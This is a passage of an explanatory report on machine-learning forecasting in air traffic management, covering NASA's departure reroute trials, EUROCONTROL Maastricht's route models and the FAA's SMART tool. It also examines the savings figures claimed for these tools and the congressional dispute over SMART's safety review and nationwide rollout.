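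Takeoff times stayed hard to predict. The learned version's errors at Dallas/Fort Worth had a standard deviation of 6.3 minutes, even though NASA measured them at pushback, when only the taxi remained. An aircraft at cruising speed covers 47 miles in that time, many times the separation minimum.

### Watching for distribution shift

Construction closed a runway at Love Field for most of the 2022 trial, so records from before the work did not reflect how the airport was operating. A model can also make errors when live data differ slightly in form from the archived data used to train it. To prevent this, NASA stores the model and the steps that prepare its inputs in a single file, so that live data go through exactly the same preparation as the training data.

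Engineers also compare each prediction with the outcome within hours. They score predictions whose inputs all turned out to be right separately from those with at least one wrong input, such as an exit point that the flight did not use. In one sample of 96 departures from Dallas/Fort Worth, the runway model was right 87.9% of the time when all inputs were right and 81.5% of the time when at least one was wrong. If accuracy falls only among flights with wrong inputs, the engineers look for the fault in the source of those inputs. The software gives a default answer when an essential input is missing, and it replaces any prediction that contradicts the airport's known operating direction. A separate nightly job stores the day's scores so that engineers can spot slow declines over months.

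None of this prevents a shift. Monitoring reveals it once predictions have started to fail, which is tolerable if the failures are cheap.

### What the savings figures mean

The most detailed figures come from the first Dallas trial, which ran from November 22, 2020 to September 17, 2021 and used the hand-built version. Of 216,391 flights eligible for a new route, the software found 1,569 candidates, dispatchers submitted 307, and traffic managers approved 112. NASA, the FAA and the airlines agreed to count 86 of these, leaving out cases such as five in which the pilots refused the change. On average, the 86 flights took off 8.1 minutes earlier and arrived 8.7 minutes earlier. The gain on arrival was larger because some flights were still assigned detours around storms that had passed, and their new routes were shorter.

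The savings that Coupe and colleagues call "actual" are partly forecast, because the researchers compared the real taxi time on the new route with the predicted taxi time on the old one, which nobody flew. The software picks flights whose filed route looks slow, so it will tend to pick flights whose delay it has overestimated. In the 2022 comparison, the hand-built version also predicted takeoffs about 1.3 minutes too late at Dallas/Fort Worth and 3.6 minutes too late at Love Field. Some of the 8.1 minutes is probably forecasting error. Withholding the suggestion for a random half of the candidates would have given a more reliable estimate, though with 112 reroutes in 300 days, collecting enough data would have been slow.

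NASA estimated fuel savings by multiplying the taxi minutes saved by the burn rate of each aircraft's engines and subtracting the fuel burned in any extra flying, using the airlines' own tables. It then added predicted, not observed, savings for the rest of the queue, treating every other aircraft as a Boeing 737-800. The estimated total was 55,244 pounds over the whole trial, roughly what one airliner burns in 11 hours of flight. NASA (2022) reported a further 24,000 pounds saved at Dallas/Fort Worth since January of that year.

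These totals are small because so few suggestions led to a reroute. In *Extrapolating the Sustainability Benefits of Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*, Zelinski, Arneson and colleagues counted 1,188 candidate reroutes at Dallas in the year from May 2022, of which dispatchers submitted 115 and traffic managers approved 59. The researchers attributed this mainly to staff shortages and workload. Another reason was that the software ignored weather further along the route, so it sometimes recommended a path that the dispatcher had filed a different route to avoid.

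The first trial also suggests that workload limited approvals. When no restrictions were in force, the number of approvals each day closely followed the number of requests (a correlation of 0.71). Under storm restrictions the correlation fell to 0.42, even though a reroute then saved 13.9 minutes at takeoff instead of 4.9. Traffic managers had to use the NASA display alongside the FAA's own systems, and they had the least time for it during storm restrictions.

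NASA reports 3,870 candidate reroutes at Houston in the 2025 fiscal year and an airline approval rate of 62%, far above the share that Dallas dispatchers had submitted. It does not say how many of the approved flights then flew the new route. It also reports that each reroute saved close to an hour of total delay across the area's flights, about three times the 2021 prediction, but does not explain the calculation.

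NASA's largest claim is that the service would save about 1,800 hours of delay a year at ten busy terminal areas. Zelinski and colleagues made a similar projection. They trained a model on the year of Dallas data to predict the weekly number of candidate reroutes from thunderstorms, delays and the number of alternative routes, then applied it to all ten areas and multiplied the result by an estimated saving per flight. A simpler formula, used as a check, gave about 20% fewer candidates. The two methods gave savings of 1,956 and 1,632 hours if airlines flew every candidate, and 113 and 95 hours at the share that Dallas traffic managers approved. The paper's preferred estimate was 217 hours, based on the share that dispatchers submitted. NASA's figure is almost exactly midway between 1,956 and 1,632, so NASA appears to have assumed that no one would decline a reroute. Houston's 62% would reduce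 the figure to about 1,100 hours, provided traffic managers agreed every time.

### Maastricht and the gridlock warning

EUROCONTROL's center at Maastricht controls high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and northwest Germany, and handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL (2026). Its traffic managers need to know hours ahead how many flights will enter each sector. Filed routes don't predict this perfectly, partly because the path an aircraft takes depends on which military areas are active that day. The center began using machine learning on this problem in 2017, according to *FABEC N-VCS* (2018), published by Frequentis, a supplier of air traffic communications.

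Belkoura (2021), in *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System*, describes how the center trained a model to predict the path an aircraft will actually fly. The inputs are the filed route, the military schedule, and fixed facts such as the departure and destination airports. The model predicts the path up to six hours before the flight reaches Maastricht's airspace. It went live in 2018 on some traffic flows and by June 2021 covered 10 to 15 percent of flights. From the start, the engineers guarded against one kind of distribution shift by giving the model map coordinates instead of waypoint names and putting military areas on a grid, so that it would keep working when someone renamed a waypoint or redrew an area.

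The center also found that a more accurate predicted route doesn't always give a more accurate sector count. A predicted path can be closer to the real one and still cross a sector that the flight never enters. Controllers' working habits also lead some flights to skip a sector that their route crosses. Belkoura's team trained a second model to predict these skips and evaluates the two models together by how closely their sector counts match the actual counts. The center has worked on takeoff times too. Naessens, Belkoura and Wangnick trained two models to predict them because the official European estimates often miss the effects of congestion and bad weather at the departure airport.

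MITRE, which also built the first conflict probe, has developed a tool that warns of airport gridlock. It predicts taxi times up to two hours ahead and alerts traffic managers when long ones, often the first sign of gridlock, are likely. McCollum reports in *Stopping Airport Gridlock in Its Tracks*, an article for MITRE, that staff at the FAA's Command Center tried the tool in summer 2022. Several times they responded by calling other facilities to plan measures such as slowing arrivals. They found that the predictions mostly matched what happened later, but McCollum gives no error rates and describes the tool as still in testing. Its accuracy, like the conflict probe's, is hard to measure in live use because managers act to prevent what it predicts.

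### What a mistake costs

When NASA's service is wrong, a flight takes a longer route to avoid a delay that would not have happened, or waits in a queue it could have left. Some of the 2021 reroutes burned more fuel than the original plan would have. A bad forecast cannot directly put two aircraft on a collision course. NASA's *Digital Information Platform Collaboration* explains that the routes come from a set approved in advance. The dispatcher, the traffic manager and the crew can each refuse a route, and once the flight is airborne, controllers separate it from other traffic as usual.

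NASA ran the trials in stages. The Dallas system ran in shadow mode throughout 2020, making predictions that nobody acted on. Before the Houston trial, an FAA safety panel met on September 11, 2024 and identified no significant risk, and operational use was approved on October 15, according to NASA's *DIP Spotlights #5*. NASA's *DIP Spotlights Issue #6* reports that United Airlines made its own safety assessment and approved the tool on January 9, 2025, after NASA had trained 41 of the airline's coordinators and managers.

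The argument for going live thus relied much more on limits on the software's use than on its accuracy. That is sensible for a service that rerouted one flight every three days in its first trial. The same argument would be weaker for a tool such as SMART, which covers the whole country and could send many flights the same way because of one bad forecast.

Maastricht's predictions feed directly into sector counts, so errors can affect controllers. If the second model wrongly predicts that flights will skip a sector, the count will be too low, and traffic managers may let in more aircraft than the sector can handle. If it fails to predict a skip, the count will be too high, probably causing a needless delay. Belkoura treats undercounting as the more serious error, but also notes that too many missed skips would make users lose trust in the model.

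## SMART: from 200 data streams to a recommendation

SMART suggests new routes and departure times for flights across the whole country, while NASA's service covers departures from a few airports. The FAA has published far less about SMART than NASA did about its service, and there is no paper on SMART's models or table of their errors. But the FAA's announcements, officials' remarks and the product that SMART resembles show what data it uses, who sees its suggestions and who can refuse them.

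### Three bidders

Bedford led the program himself, with little publicity until April 2026, when The Air Current reported that three companies were competing for it: Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses; Thales, a French aerospace and defense group that supplies air traffic systems; and Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a much smaller Boston company that was already selling planning software to airlines. Ogozalek and Pawlyk reported in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (2026) that Thales and ASI both described a tool for reducing congestion, with controllers still making the second-by-second decisions.

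Each company built a digital twin, a computer model of the national airspace that can replay past traffic and try out changes to it. In May, Bedford put all three twins at "about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). This is the only accuracy figure to have emerged for SMART, and it is hard to interpret. If it measures how closely a twin reproduces a past day, it is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because the model can draw on records of what happened. If it means that a twin forecasts 96% of flights correctly, the other 4% would be about 1,760 of the roughly 44,000 flights the FAA handles each day. Traffic managers would instead need to know how often an overload predicted two hours or two days ahead turns out to be real.

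The FAA chose ASI and announced the award on June 22 in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The fixed-price contract covers SMART and the larger platform it belongs to. It runs to June 2038 and is worth up to $875.95 million, of which the FAA committed about $11.5 million at signing.

### The platform underneath

That platform, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), will replace the Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), the software traffic managers use to compare demand with capacity and plan ground delays and reroutes. When the FAA invited companies to compete for the replacement, Bedford described the existing technology as "decades-old and struggling with performance and maintainability issues".

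In September 2025, the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* page described FMDS as a replacement for TFMS with equivalent scope and allowed five years for the change. By June 2026, the page also included plans for predictive modeling to steer flights around storms. SMART is a further addition that will use FMDS data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft leave.

SMART went into use before the rest of the platform was ready. Bedford told a House subcommittee on December 1 that the FAA had chosen it as a part it could test with airlines in the meantime, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. For now, SMART works alongside TFMS, so traffic managers can compare its forecasts with those of an older, separate system. Once FMDS replaces TFMS, the Command Center's basic counts and SMART's suggestions will come from one platform and one supplier,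 so managers will lose that comparison unless the FAA keeps some other source.

The FAA wants SMART and FMDS fully in place before the end of 2028. Philip Mann, a consultant who spent 17 years at the agency, told PhocusWire that he was optimistic about the system but doubted the date. To reach their full capabilities, both products need new aircraft tracking, better weather detection and fiber-optic lines, which the FAA also has to finish and show to work.

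### What ASI built for airlines

Flyways AI, ASI's product for airline dispatchers, is the closest public guide to how SMART might work. Alaska Airlines (2021) was its first customer. Flyways takes in weather data, airspace closures and the routes of planned and active flights. Its machine-learning models predict more than eight hours ahead how weather and traffic will affect each flight (World Airline News (2021)). The dispatcher sees the suggested routes, can try others and makes the choice.

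During a six-month trial in 2020, Alaska's dispatchers accepted about a third of the suggestions, saving an estimated 480,000 gallons of fuel. Alaska now puts the savings at roughly a million gallons a year, along with tens of thousands of flying hours, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*. The fuel figure is consistent with the trial. But a mid-sized jet burns about 750 gallons an hour, so a million gallons is about 1,300 hours of flight, and the reported hours must either include something else or be wrong.

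Bret Peyton, who manages network operations at Alaska Airlines, said it took a while to convince dispatchers that Flyways would aid their decisions and not "run rogue". He credits their change of mind to results they could see almost at once. A dispatcher follows a flight from planning to landing and soon learns whether the suggested route was a good one. A traffic manager who approves a SMART suggestion may be helping a sector hundreds of miles away, and will find it harder to learn from the outcome.

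Planning for the whole country is also a different technical problem. An airline's software can treat other traffic as fixed, since moving one flight barely changes congestion elsewhere, but the FAA's suggestions change the traffic SMART is forecasting. If SMART moves 30 flights from a crowded route to a quiet one, its forecast for the quiet route has to include those 30, plus any that airlines are moving there for their own reasons. Otherwise it will create a new bottleneck there.

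Flyways adds to this difficulty. Delta and United also use it, and ASI claims that it manages more than 40% of US air traffic, as Daleo reports in *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management*. "Manages" overstates its role, since dispatchers choose the routes. When the FAA sends an airline a suggestion, the dispatcher may well check it with software from the same company that produced the suggestion. If the two products share models or weather forecasts, they will tend to agree even when both are wrong. Neither ASI nor the FAA has published how much the products share.

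### What goes in

The FAA says SMART uses 200 data streams but has not published the full list. It has named airline schedules, flight paths, traffic volumes, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions, operational constraints and controller staffing. ASI's Phillip Buckendorf added winds, turbulence and runway closures in his interview with KUNR.

Schedules and flight paths help to predict demand. Most of the other data helps to predict capacity, which is often harder to forecast. Bedford said in May that the FAA tries to have no more than 19 aircraft in a sector at a time (AIN). A prediction of 17 would be fine on an ordinary day, but 17 may be far too many if a thunderstorm blocks half of the sector, or if the center is so short of staff that one team has to cover two sectors. The software therefore needs the right limit as well as an accurate count of aircraft, which is presumably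 why controller staffing is among the inputs. SMART can account for a shortage by sending fewer flights to the facility, but this doesn't end the shortage.

Bedford told the House subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and made 19 flights bound for Reagan National divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around it. That is plausible, but testing it would require knowing what SMART forecast before the storm arrived and how often it predicts storms that don't come.

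Three technical matters remain unpublished, and each would change how far a traffic manager should trust a suggestion:

- **The type of model.** The FAA has said only that SMART uses AI to predict traffic flows. It has not said whether the models give a single answer, such as 22 aircraft at 5:15, or a range with probabilities. A range would let a manager distinguish a near-certain overload from a one-in-four chance.
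- **Error rates.** These should cover false alarms and missed overloads separately, for each prediction horizon, with stormy days apart from calm ones. NASA and Maastricht both published some of their results.
- **Retraining.** Engineers have to refit the models as traffic changes, and SMART changes its own future training data. If managers reroute flights away from a predicted bottleneck, the records will show no bottleneck, and a careless retraining would teach the model that there was never going to be one.

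The FAA has also not explained what SMART does when one of the 200 streams is late or wrong, although NASA did explain this for its service.

### Two hours or six months

Officials have given different accounts of how far ahead SMART looks. *FAA Eyes Palantir AI to Modernize Air Traffic Control* (Reyner, 2026) describes it as extending conflict prediction from 15 minutes to two hours, but also reports Duffy saying that it could identify congestion weeks in advance. *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo) gives the longest figure, six months.

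| Horizon | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 90 minutes to 2 hours | Duffy, April 2026 (The Air Current) |
| Hours, days and even weeks | FAA launch statement, September 2026 (FedScoop) |
| Days, weeks and even months | Award of the contract for SMART and FMDS, June 2026 (FAA) |
| 3 months | Bedford, May 2026 (AIN) |
| Up to 6 months | Transportation Department officials (Daleo) |

All of these could be true if SMART makes several kinds of forecast. Todd Donovan, a Thales vice president, described such planning while his company was still competing, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект влиза в управлението на полетите в САЩ*, a Bulgarian summary of Politico's reporting. Planning would start from airline schedules months ahead and add the weather forecast as the day of the flight approached.

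Three months ahead, software can find a clash like the one in Bedford's LaGuardia example by comparing the published schedule with an airport's usual capacity, planned runway work and typical seasonal weather. This hardly needs machine learning. Any experienced traffic manager could also name the hot spots Mann gave as examples, which were Newark over the winter holidays and the big summer air show at Oshkosh, Wisconsin. A day ahead, the weather forecast makes it possible to guess how far a storm will cut the landing rate. Learned models probably have most to add in the last few hours, when flight plans, staffing and storm positions are known but traffic has not yet built up.

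Officials have presented only one of these horizons, Duffy's two hours, as a longer version of the controller's 15-minute warning. The comparison is misleading because a two-hour forecast can't pick out particular pairs of aircraft. Donovan also blurred the distinction by saying that SMART was not for separating aircraft, then adding that it could prevent cases in which two aircraft's paths came dangerously close.

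### One flight from Tampa

The Transportation Department described one recommendation in an email quoted in The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport*. A cargo flight from Tampa was due at Dallas/Fort Worth when demand exceeded capacity. SMART recommended a shorter route further south, air traffic staff accepted it, and the aircraft arrived 12 minutes early. The department did not give the date or the operator.

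A suggestion like this begins at the SMART center in Washington, which the FAA built with ASI. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, FAA specialists there review the data and send a recommendation to the Command Center in Warrenton. The Command Center passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on it. The airline can also decline a new route. The FAA has published this sequence but little about the checks, so the second column below lists what each group's ordinary job equips it to check.

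| Who | What they can check | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists at the SMART center | Whether the data look right, for example whether a storm or closure is real | Sending the suggestion on |
| Command Center | Whether it fits national measures already in force, such as a ground delay at the destination | Probably the suggestion, though accounts mention only that it passes suggestions on |
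| Local facility managers | Their own staffing, weather and workload | The suggestion, which they can "accept or pass" |
| Airline dispatcher and captain | Fuel, the aircraft and the weather along the new route | The new route |
| Controllers | The aircraft around the flight at that moment | Any route, turn or altitude that would break separation |

MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* attributes the "accept or pass" wording to the FAA. In the Tampa case, the department said that "air traffic controllers" accepted the recommendation. It may have used the term loosely to mean facility managers, since controllers don't choose flights for rerouting.

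Rejecting a suggestion at any of these stages carries little risk, because the flight keeps its old route and at worst meets the delay that SMART predicted. But nobody in the chain can redo the forecast by hand from 200 data streams, so in practice each person judges whether the suggestion looks reasonable given what they know. A manager in Jacksonville can tell whether Jacksonville has room for the flight, but can't easily tell whether Dallas will be too busy at six o'clock. SMART's users, like the Dallas traffic managers in NASA's trial, will also have the least time to judge suggestions during storms.

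The review also covers only the suggestions SMART makes. If SMART wrongly predicts that a sector will have room, it makes no suggestion, so the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers have nothing to review. They would have to notice the overload another way, such as from the counts in TFMS or a call from the facility.

The Tampa case is an odd example of relieving congestion. If Dallas/Fort Worth had more arrivals than it could land, getting one flight there 12 minutes sooner would help only if it then arrived before the peak. Otherwise, it would join the same queue earlier. "Early" is also ambiguous, because airlines add time to their schedules to absorb delays, so a flight can arrive 12 minutes before its scheduled time without any help.

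### From Washington to all 22 centers

Steve Fulton, an FAA technical pilot, said the first demonstration of SMART would cover cruising traffic in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo. It would exclude the crowded low airspace near airports, including the area where an airliner and a helicopter collided beside Reagan National in January 2025.

Limited operations started on September 21 for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. At the launch, Duffy told reporters "we slow roll this" and said travelers might not notice a change by Christmas. The Dallas Morning News reports that the FAA extended SMART to the Jacksonville, Miami and Atlanta centers. On November 10, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that SMART covered all 22 centers. Bedford later said the agency expanded it because airlines and other users wanted to test it on routes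 outside the capital region. Members of Congress have asked what safety evidence supported the decision, and the controllers' union says the FAA did not involve the union in designing or testing the tool.

Bedford told the House subcommittee that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centers. Its expansion to 22 centers therefore does not mean that controllers there have new software on their screens. The expansion lets the specialists in Washington send local managers suggestions for flights anywhere in the country.

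### 180 flights

The FAA reported its first results with the expansion. SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The totals are small:

180 flights × 10 minutes = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours

180 flights × 80 gallons = 14,400 gallons

SMART rerouted an average of 3.6 flights a day over the 50 days. The FAA handled 44,000 flights a day, so SMART rerouted roughly one in 12,000. Averaged over all of the approximately 2.2 million flights in that period, the time saved was a twentieth of a second per flight.

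The national total is a harsh comparison for a trial that began at three airports. Pope places the 180 reroutes in the Washington area, while The Dallas Morning News gives nearly 180 across the United States. If Pope is right, a fairer comparison is with the roughly 2,000 flights a day that use the three airports, of which SMART would still have rerouted only about one in 550. NASA's first Dallas trial produced one reroute every three days. SMART's daily rate is about ten times as high, though it had far more flights to choose from. Alaska's claimed savings from Flyways come to about 2,700 gallons a day at a single airline, compared with 288 for SMART.

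The fuel and time figures are at least consistent with each other. A mid-sized jet burns about 125 gallons in 10 minutes of flight and much less while taxiing, so 80 gallons would fit time saved partly in the air and partly on the ground, or smaller jets, which are common at Reagan National.

The FAA did not say how it calculated the savings or what period it used for comparison, as El Destape's *Cuál es el país que comenzará a usar IA para reordenar vuelos* points out. Of the baselines it could have used, the published schedule would make the savings look largest, because schedules are padded. The average time for the same route in earlier weeks would mix SMART's effect with changes in wind and weather. The most natural choice is SMART's own forecast for the flight's original route, which would probably exaggerate the savings, as happened in NASA's trial.

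The figures also exclude effects on other aircraft. A rerouted flight may free a place in one queue and take one in another. The figures don't show how many suggestions managers and airlines rejected, or whether any of the 180 flights lost time.

A staged rollout could have resolved much of this. If the FAA had added centers a few at a time in random order, it could have compared delays at centers with and without SMART on the same days and in the same weather. It lost that comparison by extending SMART to every center by November. The agency could still withhold a random share of suggestions, which NASA's trial did not do either. At 3.6 reroutes a day the test would take months, but with 22 centers it might go faster.

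### Who sets the schedule

The heads of United, Delta, American and Southwest publicly welcomed SMART. Scott Kirby of United said that it "has the potential to significantly reduce delays and cancellations during weather events", according to ExecutiveGov. Ed Bastian said that Delta was taking an active part in development. Delta and United were already ASI customers. The airlines had at first been less enthusiastic in private, and Bedford said in May that they worried the FAA wanted to write their schedules.

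Some of his own remarks gave them reason to. He told a Senate hearing that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself instead of relying on airlines to "simply schedule however they want" (WWNO). According to Walker's *FAA Chief*, he said that airlines would need to change their behavior. He replied to the airlines that the FAA did not want to schedule them but needed them to stop all trying to land at one airport at the same time. On October 20, he said that SMART was not meant to "nationalise" schedules and that the FAA would use it to "provide recommendations to the airlines on their own schedules" (CAPA, *FAA Administrator*, 2026).

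Recommendations may be enough on the day of a flight, when a new route can save the airline time and fuel, but they are weaker months in advance. If seven airlines want to land at two o'clock, each would prefer that the others move. An airline that follows the FAA's advice and shifts to 2:40 leaves its rivals the time that passengers prefer, and they benefit from the shorter queue too. Competition law generally stops airlines from agreeing among themselves who should move. The FAA could arrange it, but it would have to choose, or at least propose, which airlines move. An agency spokesperson told PhocusWire that it was working with airlines on a procedure that would be fair to all of them.

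Bedford said the FAA was already cutting delays at Chicago O'Hare with a "blunt force maneuver". He would prefer to find the trouble spots three months in advance and have airlines shift their times a little. Mann expects the agency to use the forecasts to thin out schedules, which may sometimes leave travelers with fewer flights to choose from. Michael Baiada, a former United pilot, thinks airlines are better placed to manage their own queues and that handing the job to the government is "just bad business". His company sells software for managing those queues, so he has a commercial interest. Bedford's promise covers recommendations, and airlines do not yet know what the FAA will do about a crowded hour if they all reject them.

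## How SMART was approved, and the dispute over its evidence

The FAA put SMART into use 91 days after awarding the contract. It has not published a safety assessment of the tool, and members of Congress have been asking for one since October. The agency's general rules, which are public, describe what an assessment should contain.

### How the FAA approves changes to its own systems

Staff start with a preliminary assessment, which determines how much analysis a change needs. A change that needs the full process goes through the five steps in the FAA's safety manual. The right-hand column applies these steps to a planning tool only as an illustration, because the FAA has not released its own analysis of SMART.

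| Step | What it could involve for a planning tool |
|---|---|
| Describe the system | List who sees the forecasts and which other systems and facilities they affect |
| Identify hazards | For example, a forecast that misses an overloaded sector |
| Analyze the risk | Judge how bad the credible results would be, and how likely, given the protections already in place |
| Assess the risk | Plot each hazard on a risk matrix |
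| Treat the risk | Choose measures to reduce the risk and predict how much will remain |

A risk matrix is a grid that plots the severity of a harm against its likelihood. The FAA rates severity from minimal to catastrophic and likelihood from frequent to extremely improbable, so a frequent but minor problem can rate lower than a very rare collision. SKYbrary's *Risk Assessment Matrix* (2023) reproduces an older FAA grid for airlines, in which red cells mark unacceptable combinations that need further work. Under the FAA's agency-wide policy, an office may use its own definitions of severity and likelihood if a change affects that office alone. A team from several offices uses the standard grid unless they all agree on another method.

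Staff then set measurable goals, called safety performance targets, to check that the remaining risk is as low as they predicted, and plan how to monitor them. So if SMART went through the full process, the FAA should already have some of the benchmarks lawmakers are asking for.

For new equipment, the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2020) also ties safety work to each decision in a purchase. Some of this work, including a safety plan and an operational safety assessment, comes before the agency starts to analyze the investment. The in-service decision, the formal approval for operational use, comes later. The FAA has not said whether it designated SMART for an independent operational assessment.

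The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service and the organization it supervises both ultimately answer to Bedford, who led the SMART program himself. Nobody inside the FAA can therefore overrule the tool's main sponsor, though that doesn't mean the oversight office went easy on SMART. The outside checks are slower. GAO audits at the request of Congress, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents after they happen.

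### The 2024 roadmap and the White House rules

In 2024 the FAA was known for moving slowly on AI. It was working with NASA on a plan to certify AI for the national airspace, and it acknowledged that it still had to adapt risk management methods from other institutions, according to FedScoop's *In deploying AI, the Federal Aviation Administration faces unique challenges*. Anand Rao, who teaches data science at Carnegie Mellon, called the approach "conservative, cautious".

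The agency published its roadmap for AI safety assurance that year. It proposed to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving on to riskier ones. The roadmap also distinguished models that stay fixed until someone retrains them from models that keep learning in use and can drift from the version engineers tested. The FAA has not said which kind SMART uses. The roadmap stated the agency's intentions but did not set a test that SMART had to pass.

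In 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies. Lawmakers summarized the relevant part in an October 9 letter to Duffy and Bedford (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The memorandum treats AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deploying it, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators. An agency that decides a tool is not high-impact, or that waives one of these requirements, must put that decision in writing.

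The lawmakers asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact, and it has not answered publicly. SMART seems to fit the part of the definition about managing transit, since it is software for managing air traffic. The FAA could argue that SMART doesn't control transit because it sends no instructions to aircraft. By the lawmakers' account of the rules, a document should exist whether or not SMART was classed as high-impact, so the FAA could settle the question by releasing it.

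Bianco argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the debate over SMART comes three years too late, because the FAA has already approved an AI-augmented collision avoidance system. The designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, computed its advice in advance from a model of how aircraft move. They could run it through huge numbers of simulated encounters and count the near-collisions. Its approval shows that the FAA can assess unusual software when there is a clear measure of failure. The FAA has not published an equivalent measure for SMART.

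### Warnings before the launch

Bedford said in May that he hoped to run a "soft test" of SMART in September and have it operational before the end of the year, according to CAPA's *FAA hoping to test SMART system in Sep-2026* (2026). A month later, Steve Fulton, a senior certification advisor at the FAA, said that operators working with the agency on the September rollout were complaining that the FAA was going too fast, which he called unusual (Jalopnik).

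On September 14, a week before the launch, GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the lifetime cost of the wider modernization of air traffic control, for which Congress had provided $12.5 billion. Officials gave GAO cost figures for the first phase but could not produce the analysis behind them. The figures also left out government costs, most operating costs and the whole second phase, for which the FAA says it will need about $10.2 billion. *US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes GAO as saying that the FAA was "buying delivery speed at the risk of cost uncertainty". The FAA also had 11,389 project schedules for the first phase and no master schedule to connect them, so it was planning several installations at the same sites, generally without trying to limit the disruption to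 controllers. GAO recommended a proper cost estimate and a master schedule, and the Transportation Department partly agreed with both recommendations.

GAO examined costs and schedules, so its findings are not evidence about SMART's safety, but they are relevant to how well the FAA can assess it. In its manual, the FAA tells staff to look for safety gaps that arise when several new systems are introduced on different timelines, which is hard to do without a common schedule. GAO also gave the best argument for hurrying, which is that the old equipment is prone to failure and relying on it for longer would mean more delays and safety incidents. But that argument applies mainly to replacing old equipment, and SMART has so far been an addition.

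### The charges and the FAA's replies

On launch day, September 21, the controllers' union said that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing SMART and could not yet say how it would affect controllers. The union did not oppose the idea. Its president, Nick Daniels, had said in April that people would continue to separate aircraft, but that the country lacked a system for managing the airspace before the day begins. Also on launch day, Beyer called for the FAA to suspend SMART until controllers' feedback and independent stress testing had shown it was safe. He said he had learned that controllers had no training on it before it was adopted at the Washington airports (Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026)).

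The FAA replied that SMART is a tool for staff other than controllers, and that people review everything it suggests. Buckendorf, whose company builds it, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision". The FAA's reply fairly addresses the complaint about controllers' training, since controllers don't operate the tool, but it doesn't explain how the traffic managers who do use it were prepared. The agency's launch fact sheet said that testing and staff training would continue after the start (FedScoop). Bedford also spoke to Beyer, who said the conversation had eased some of his worries, Graham (2026) reported on October 2 in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

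A week later Beyer helped to lead the October 9 letter, in which more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART and answer 18 questions by October 19. They said that several sources had told them that frontline safety workers heard about the launch only days ahead, or not at all. Among other things, they asked:

- whether the FAA had made a formal in-service decision, and who made it
- whether it had completed and signed a safety risk document, or had skipped or shortened any reviews to meet the September date
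- how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage
- whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and where the FAA records this
- what would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation

According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, the Transportation Department said that SMART only makes recommendations, which FAA staff can reject, and does not control aircraft. This response addresses the concern behind the letter but answers few of its questions.

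On October 13, Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, and 22 colleagues asked GAO to audit SMART and FMDS. They wanted GAO to examine the FAA's risk assessments, its plans for testing and certifying the software, and whether it had set measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also questioned the choice of Washington's crowded airspace for the first trial (MeriTalk). The lawmakers set no deadline, and GAO has not published any findings on SMART.

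The FAA expanded SMART nationwide on November 10, 50 days into the 90-day evaluation that the lawmakers had expected it to finish first. Its announcement did not address their questions about testing and training, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. Even the full evaluation would have been a limited test because it would have covered only autumn. Summer thunderstorms cause many of the worst traffic problems, and SMART has not yet been used during a summer.

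Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to Bedford on November 24 about the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked for the data behind the decision by November 30, and details of the backups that would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. They also mentioned reports that staff might have faced reprisals for warning that the rollout was too fast. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly (CNA). The lawmakers also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of November 13, but the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, noting that SMART feeds no information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb).

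No investigator has published a finding on the retaliation charge. It would matter a great deal if true, because the FAA relies on its staff to report hazards that its analysts missed, and its manual describes a confidential program for doing so. Bedford told senators why such reports matter, acknowledging in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* that there had been warning signals in the airspace before the January 2025 collision near Reagan National, and that the FAA had failed to act on the data.

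At the House hearing on December 1, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded its use because airspace users wanted to try it on other routes. When Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready, Bedford named none. He said the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and kept the tool separate from controllers' systems (MeriTalk). Johnson worried that the agency was starting to "confuse speed with progress" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*, 2026).

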